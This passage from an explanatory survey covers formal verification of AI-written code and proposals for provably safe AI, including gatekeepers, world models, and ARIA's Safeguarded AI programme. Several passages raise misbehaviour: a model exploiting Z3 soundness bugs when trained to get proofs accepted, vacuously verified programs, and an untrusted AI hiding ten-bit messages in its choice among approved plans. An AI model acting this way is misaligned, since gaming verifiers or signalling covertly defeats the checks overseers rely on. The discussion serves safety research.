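The three sets contain different problems, so the gaps are not due only to the languages. Bursuc and colleagues also reported that models had reached 96% on restoring Dafny hints, up from 68% a year earlier.

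Models score much lower when they also have to write the specification from a description in ordinary language. VeriContest, a 2026 Rust benchmark, tests this on programming-contest problems. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 5.51% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the benchmark's 687 LeetCode problems and reports 7.79% for its own system. The two systems had different budgets for attempts and repairs, so the difference means little. By 2026, filling in hints for Dafny was nearly solved on the older benchmark, but attempts to turn a plain request into verified code with an adequate specification usually failed.

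### Empty and weak specifications

The following Dafny method is supposed to return the largest number in a list. Dafny accepts it:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The "requires" line is a precondition. A postcondition would begin with "ensures", and since there is none, Z3 does not have to prove anything about the result. Adding a postcondition is not enough if it is too weak:

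```
predicate IsMax(a: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures IsMax(a, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Z3 now has to prove that 0 ≥ 0, and it succeeds. The method passes verification, but it returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. Dafny would have rejected the code if IsMax had required that m is in the list and that no element exceeds it.

Vempaty and colleagues examined how often this kind of gap occurs when models write the code. They separate three things that "verified" can mean:

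- **Acceptance:** the verifier reports no errors.
- **Binding:** at least one postcondition refers to a predicate or function in a separate specification file.
- **Fidelity:** the specification expresses what the user wanted.

For the first part of the audit, they rebuilt a published system in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three benchmarks.

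| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 1,625 | 2,217 | 9,731 |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Accepted programs that pass the binding test | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The headline result on HumanEval is an acceptance rate of 99.1% and a binding rate of 1.9%. The binding rate is the share of accepted programs with a postcondition that names something from the specification file. It does not measure how many proofs were meaningful, because a complete postcondition written directly in the method, such as "the result equals 2x", fails the binding test, and the useless IsMax above passes it.

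Of the accepted HumanEval programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, which is stronger evidence of empty verification. Dafny had proved general properties of these programs, such as termination, but nothing about their results. Still, 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. The example in the system's prompt probably explains much of the gap. It had no postcondition and expressed the expected results as "expect" statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The audit used one model family and did not vary the prompt, so other systems may give very different figures.

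For fidelity, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, VCG, which runs Dafny with Z3 and rejects any component that fails the binding test. They added this test after an internal audit showed that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted failed it. VCG produced 1,080 fully verified programs for one set of Rust problems and 1,545 for the VeriContest problems. Hidden tests still found errors in 11.5% of the first group and 14.8% of the second. Weak specifications could be the cause, but so could the translation from Dafny to Rust or the tests.

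### Testing the specification

One of VeriContest's checks, Post2Exe, tests a specification by turning its postcondition into runnable code and giving it right and wrong outputs. The weak IsMax fails this check because, for the list [5, 3, 7], it accepts the wrong answer, 0, as well as the right answer, 7. Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's checks, including Post2Exe, to 1,316 VCG programs that had been verified and had passed the hidden tests, and only 535 passed every check. They recommend that developers who report how many programs a verifier accepted also report a binding or fidelity measure.

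*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) treats the specification as the central problem of AI-written code. The title is Lahiri's term for turning what a user wants into something a machine can check. The result could be a handful of tests, a postcondition or a full formal specification, depending on how much reliability the user needs. Only the user knows what was intended, so no automatic method can settle whether a specification is right. Tests can still expose many errors before any code exists, by showing whether a specification accepts known correct outputs and rejects altered ones.

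Expert review alone can miss such errors. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two arrays share. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays and ruled out duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an automatic check found that an empty result always satisfied it. The repair was to also require every shared element to be in the result. Across the evaluation, such checks found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent.

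Benchmark designers make similar mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code in Lean, and flagged problems in 80 of its reference entries. CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted all the findings.

People may find it easier to judge examples than formulas. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and colleagues first described in 2022, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers working on small benchmark problems, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. Lahiri considers it an open question how to specify software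 with concurrency, changing state and many dependencies.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Some useful properties are almost the same for every program, so nobody has to formalise a new intention for each one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that used one such property. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source libraries by running them on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned existing tests of this kind into formal specifications, and the language model Claude wrote proofs that the compiled programs meet them.

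The proofs cover 239 test entry points in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A fuzz test can try only some of these inputs. The work took a few weeks.

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant that, like Lean, has a small kernel. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Rocq's kernel checked them, so accepting the results does not require trusting an SMT solver.

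A smaller part of the project did use an SMT-based verifier. The model wrote a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python, with a Verus proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard implementation, behaves. To test that description against CPython itself, the researchers ran both on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

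While writing the library proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The guarantee applies only to the libraries' tested entry points, and a program that doesn't crash can still give wrong results. The proofs model each program as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and they assume that Linux and the hardware behave as modeled. They do not cover faults from multithreading or dynamic linking. Claude also failed to prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications.

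### Lean or an SMT solver

Models succeeded on only 27% of the Lean tasks in the 2025 benchmark, but a year later, in the Anthropic project, Claude was completing very long proofs for a proof assistant. The project used Rocq for existing machine code and Verus for new Rust code, so it does not show a general move to Lean. There is some evidence that developers are turning to Lean for other work. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of a software kit, mostly in Lean, and obtained 16 sets of proposed fixes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses this case and points out that such a run can find bugs without proving the code correct.

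Leonardo de Moura, who designed Z3 with Bjørner, later created Lean and now argues that AI-written code should be checked in Lean. In Lorica's (2026) interview with him, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura stresses that users need to trust only Lean's kernel. They can also export a proof and run it through separate checkers, two of which have been proved correct. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a language model's invented proofs do no harm if a reliable checker rejects them and makes the model try again.

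This argument is weaker for Dafny because of Z3's soundness bugs. A model that makes thousands of attempts might find such a bug by accident, and training that rewards accepted proofs could then encourage the model to exploit it. Lean also gives a model more information when a proof fails. It shows what remains to be proved after each step, whereas Dafny may report little beyond which condition failed.

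SMT solvers still have practical advantages. Z3 often proves a condition within seconds without being given the proof steps, so the model has less to write and can test many versions of a program quickly. Z3's counterexamples can also show the model what to fix, whereas a failed Lean proof may only mean that the model chose the wrong steps. These advantages shrink for conditions with quantifiers, because Z3 often returns "unknown" for them, and any values it returns with that result may not be a real counterexample.

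Lean also has difficulty with large programs. Several tools generate verification conditions inside Lean, including Velvet, which resembles Dafny, but according to slides from Lean (2026), this approach "has not scaled so far" in proof assistants. The two kinds of tool are becoming more alike. Lean's automatic tactic grind uses congruence closure and E-matching, as Z3 does, and produces a proof that the kernel can check. A developer could also use a solver to find mistakes while the code is changing, then have a model write a kernel-checked proof of the finished version.

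### AI agents and Z3's own code

Since 2025, GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which uses language models, has contributed changes to Z3's public repository alongside the human developers. Fuzzing and independent certificate checks, the existing safeguards against soundness bugs, work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the change.

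## From 2023: proposals to prove AI systems safe

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed extending program verification to advanced AI systems and to the computers and machines they use. Tests can reveal flaws but cannot rule them out, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect a hostile and highly capable AI to find the flaws that testers miss. A proof would limit even a superintelligent system, because no amount of intelligence would let it do something that is provably impossible.

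### Code that carries its proof

The proposal starts with proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. George Necula developed the idea in the 1990s for simpler properties, such as the correct use of data types. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs. People would keep control of the program that checks the proofs and, with help from AI, the specification.

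Provably compliant hardware would run only code of this kind. Provable contracts would extend the check to physical actions. Before a drone takes off or a machine synthesises DNA, secure hardware would test the planned action against a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that wants to release an engineered virus. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating. The scheme depends on a global standard requiring every maker of powerful hardware to build in the checks.

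Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect to prove much about large neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy. In their proposal, networks do the learning, and AI then turns what they have learned into ordinary code, either by writing it directly or by analysing a trained network from the inside. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because networks excel at learning but have no special advantage in running a finished algorithm. They concede that an AI may need to be human-level to write out its own knowledge as code, which some researchers think would be too late. Tegmark (2025) conjectures in *Provably Safe AI* that AI can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge when the network is more intelligent. His team is applying the approach to the messaging app Signal.

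The plan also relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so splitting a proof greatly reduces the search. A proof consisting of 40 yes-or-no choices has 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion, while two separate halves of 20 choices have about two million between them. Someone still has to find a good halfway point, much as a programmer has to find a loop invariant. Checking is far easier, and the proof system Metamath has a checker of only 300 lines.

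Tegmark and Omohundro mention Z3 once, writing that SAT solvers such as Z3 "do an excellent job on practical problems" when proving theorems in propositional logic. This describes only Z3's core and omits the arithmetic, arrays and quantifiers that verifiers need, for which Z3 can answer "unknown". They also praise Dafny without mentioning that its users normally trust all of Z3, which is about half a million lines of code instead of 300.

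### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety is probably the only way to control highly capable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them. A safety property without a proof must therefore be false in at least one such structure. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, there must be a way to violate the property, and that a powerful AI may well find it.

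But a model of the axioms need not be a physically possible attack. Suppose the axioms for a heater specify that it starts at 20 °C and switches off above 80 °C, but not how fast it heats. Then "the temperature never exceeds 100 °C" can't be proved, because the axioms allow a jump from 79 °C to 500 °C in one step. No real heater can do this, so the proof fails only because the axioms are incomplete. If we add axioms that the temperature rises by at most 1 °C per step and never rises while the heater is off, the peak is at most 81 °C and the property can be proved.

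A complete description of a finite computer avoids this problem. The property either holds in every state the computer can reach or fails in at least one, so checking all of those states would prove or disprove it. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with nearly 2,500 digits. A shorter proof may exist, but the theorem does not guarantee one. A system can therefore be safe even though no human or AI will ever find a proof.

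A proof does not rule out attacks that its axioms ignore, either. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that reads certain rows of a memory chip in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. The usual description of a computer does not allow this, so he proposes including the physics of the chip in the formal model. The completeness theorem thus does not establish that provable safety is the only path, though a proof is better protection against a determined attacker than a record of failed attacks.

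### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. A guaranteed safe AI system needs three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model.

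Each part can be weak or strong. A world model may be an opaque learned simulator, a set of equations that experts have audited, or an abstraction proved from the laws of physics. A specification may be a text that an AI interprets, or a formal statement of a few limited properties. At the far end of the scale, it would express everything that people want. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10:

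| Level | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Improvised tests, standard tests, then randomised tests | Evidence about the cases tried |
| 4–5 | Automated search for failures, from outside and then with access to internal states | Evidence from harder cases |
| 6–7 | Search that would eventually cover every input, at level 7 starting with the likeliest problems | Full coverage, but only after infinite time |
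| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much the search has covered | A known remainder after finite time |
| 9 | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero | A guarantee relative to the world model |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read | A guarantee that people can check themselves |

Dalrymple and colleagues require level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. A level 7 search would cover everything if it ran forever, but if it stopped after a year, nobody could tell how much it had missed.

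Z3 could serve as a level 9 verifier when the world model and the specification are written as formulas in its theories. An "unsat" result would then mean that the model contains no violation of the specification, barring a soundness bug in Z3. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a certificate that outsiders can audit, which "unsat" alone does not provide. Z3 has no theory of probability, so another tool would first have to turn probabilistic claims into arithmetic. Z3 could also compare draft specifications, but it could not write the world model, check whether the model matches reality, or decide which outcomes count as harm.

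### A braking check

Dalrymple and colleagues use a self-driving car as one example. In a much simplified version, the car is traveling at 20 m/s toward an obstacle 50 m ahead, and the AI proposes to brake now. A gatekeeper, the component that blocks any action without a proof, must either allow or reject this plan.

The world model says that the brakes respond after a delay t of at most 0.5 seconds and then slow the car at a constant rate b of at least 6 m/s². The car covers 20t metres during the delay and 20²/(2b) = 200/b metres while braking. The specification says that it must stop before the obstacle. The gatekeeper asks Z3 whether the car can fail to do so:

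0 ≤ t ≤ 0.5, b ≥ 6, 20t + 200/b ≥ 50

The worst case is 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m, so Z3 should answer "unsat", and the gatekeeper then allows the plan. To prove this, multiplying the last condition by b gives 200 ≥ (50 − 20t)b. This is a contradiction, because 50 − 20t is at least 40 and b is at least 6, which makes the right side at least 240. The multiplied formula contains only sums and products of real numbers. Formulas of this kind are decidable, so Z3 need not answer "unknown" if it has enough time.

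If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car needs 10 + 50 = 60 m to stop with the full delay, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The proof is still correct, and a proof assistant would accept it, because it assumes that b is at least 6. If the world model had allowed b = 4, Z3 would have returned "sat" with a counterexample such as t = 0.5 and b = 4, and the gatekeeper would have detected that braking might not be enough.

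### Specifying harm

"Never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise than "stop before the obstacle". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure can stand in for harm, but it may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

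One reply is to specify safety for the whole system rather than for each part. Nobody can state formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image, but a specification can require that the car not hit anyone. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with properties that are easy to state, for example that nobody can log in without valid credentials. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* limits the scope further. Ammann, a co-author of the framework, considers it unsuitable for chatbots but promising for electricity grids and supply chains.

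Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, objects to this defense in a comment on Ammann's post. He complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of frontier AI to argue that it is important, though he grants that the two arguments often come from different people. The complaint is a fair one against the 2023 proposal, which was presented as an answer to AI that lies, escapes or invents bioweapons. Proofs about a power grid's control system may be valuable, but they do not address those dangers.

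The debate over DNA synthesis shows how a claim can narrow when someone tries to specify it. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that design software should produce only what is provably safe for humans. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. A program can easily check a sequence against such a list, but the board would have to judge which sequences are harmless, and the machine would refuse every new sequence until the board had approved it.

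Ammann suggests a more ambitious test. A virus has to enter human cells, so a checker could model each viral protein against each protein on the cell surface and reject any sequence that might allow entry. This would avoid simulating a whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann says the test is beyond current capabilities.

### Modelling the physical world

The wet road illustrates a second objection, that proofs apply to simplified descriptions of the world and not to the world itself. The critic Andrew Dickson has argued this in detail, using the example of the Perseverance mission to Mars. Its engineers used formal verification on the lander's computer system, which ruled out certain internal design errors but did not guarantee that the lander would reach the surface safely or that no transistor would fail.

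Ammann replies that a world model can be sound without being exact. The range it allows for the car's braking only has to include the true value. A model with b ≥ 4 covers both dry and wet roads. At 18 m/s, the worst stopping distance is then 9 + 40.5 = 49.5 m, just short of the obstacle. But if the model must also cover ice, where b might be as low as 1, the car has to approach at no more than about 9.5 m/s, even on a dry day. A wider range makes the guarantee more reliable but the system less useful, and in open-ended settings the range needed for soundness may rule out almost every action.

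Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest accounting for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε per step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and ten steps per second, this lower bound falls to about 90% after 100 seconds. Guarantees over long periods therefore need extremely reliable models, and somebody has to justify the value of ε with evidence from outside the proof.

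A runtime monitor can reduce the risk by comparing observations with the world model and switching to a backup controller when they disagree. In a related design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still take over after the next step, rather than predict the whole journey. Suppose the car's AI plans to keep going at 20 m/s for as long as possible, and the gatekeeper checks its plan every 0.1 seconds. From 46 m away, another step leaves 44 m, which is enough because the backup can stop the car within 43.3 m. From 44 m, another step would leave only 42 m, so the backup brakes at once.

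Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring tests that model. Still, the remark shows that "guaranteed" means much less here than in everyday speech.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general defence. They argue that an AI can endanger humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work, so the world must be predictable enough for accurate models. But even if an AI can predict the world, people may not be able to write down or audit the model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable. They propose allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead, which brings back the problem of wide ranges.

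This dispute led to a bet. Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. In the discussion of their post, Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of the 2024 framework. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a formally verified design and at least three working copies. If someone has, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock. The co-author later put his own chances of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

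### Neural networks and gatekeepers

Hatfield-Dodds also argued in his talk that neural networks are much too large to verify, and that even a "very small" model with a few billion parameters was far beyond the tools of the time.

A common unit in a neural network takes a number x and returns y = max(0, x). A solver can encode this as "x ≤ 0 and y = 0, or x > 0 and y = x". Fifty such units give 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases, about a quadrillion. Learned clauses can exclude many of them, but large models have far more units.

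Other methods avoid the cases by tracking the range of each value, but these ranges can become too wide to be useful. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a simple method gives it a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two terms as independent. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Omohundro pointed out that better methods track how values are related or split the ranges, but he accepted that bounding the behaviour of the networks behind language models may not be fruitful.

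Ammann and Omohundro therefore want to verify what a large model proposes rather than the model itself. In the braking example, Z3 receives the same formula whether the plan comes from a person or from a network with a trillion parameters. This answers the objection about size as long as every dangerous action passes through the gatekeeper and the gatekeeper has time to check it.

An untrusted AI could still use its choice among safe plans to send a hidden message. If 1,024 plans pass the check, choosing one of them can convey ten bits. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. For the many useful tasks that have more than one good solution, such as designing a drug or writing a program, Ammann proposes limiting how much information the choice can carry.

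Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Because a developer who requires proofs may lose to competitors who don't, Tegmark and Omohundro want the requirement built into hardware everywhere.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such a gatekeeper began in Britain in 2024, when the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, launched Safeguarded AI under David "davidad" Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verifiable gatekeepers.

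The programme had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for writing world models and proofs, but ARIA dropped that part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA decided to focus on tools that such models could use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

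Ammann, who had become programme director by May 2026, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The shift fits Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would soon get much better at finding proofs. But their plan also requires a global hardware standard, and the programme closest to their ideas no longer relies on that kind of agreement.

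SMT solvers have a small role in the new plan. Ammann lists certificates from SMT solvers in two formats, Alethe and LFSC, among the kinds of evidence the tools should handle. The list does not include Z3's own proof format. The tools would store specifications and proofs in a shared database that accepts a theorem only after checking its proof, so that many AI agents could work on a large system at once. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme also funds ways for people to audit these.

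Ammann warns that a direct proof "may not be tractable" for systems with neural controllers, such as a power grid run by a neural network. She favours certificates that AI learns and a small program checks. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks at every step until the system settles. If a controller halves an error x at each step, x² works because (x/2)² is smaller than x² for every x except 0, which Z3 can prove. With a neural controller, the formula for Z3 must also describe how the network responds in every state, so the size of the network matters again. Checking a proposed function is still much easier than finding one.
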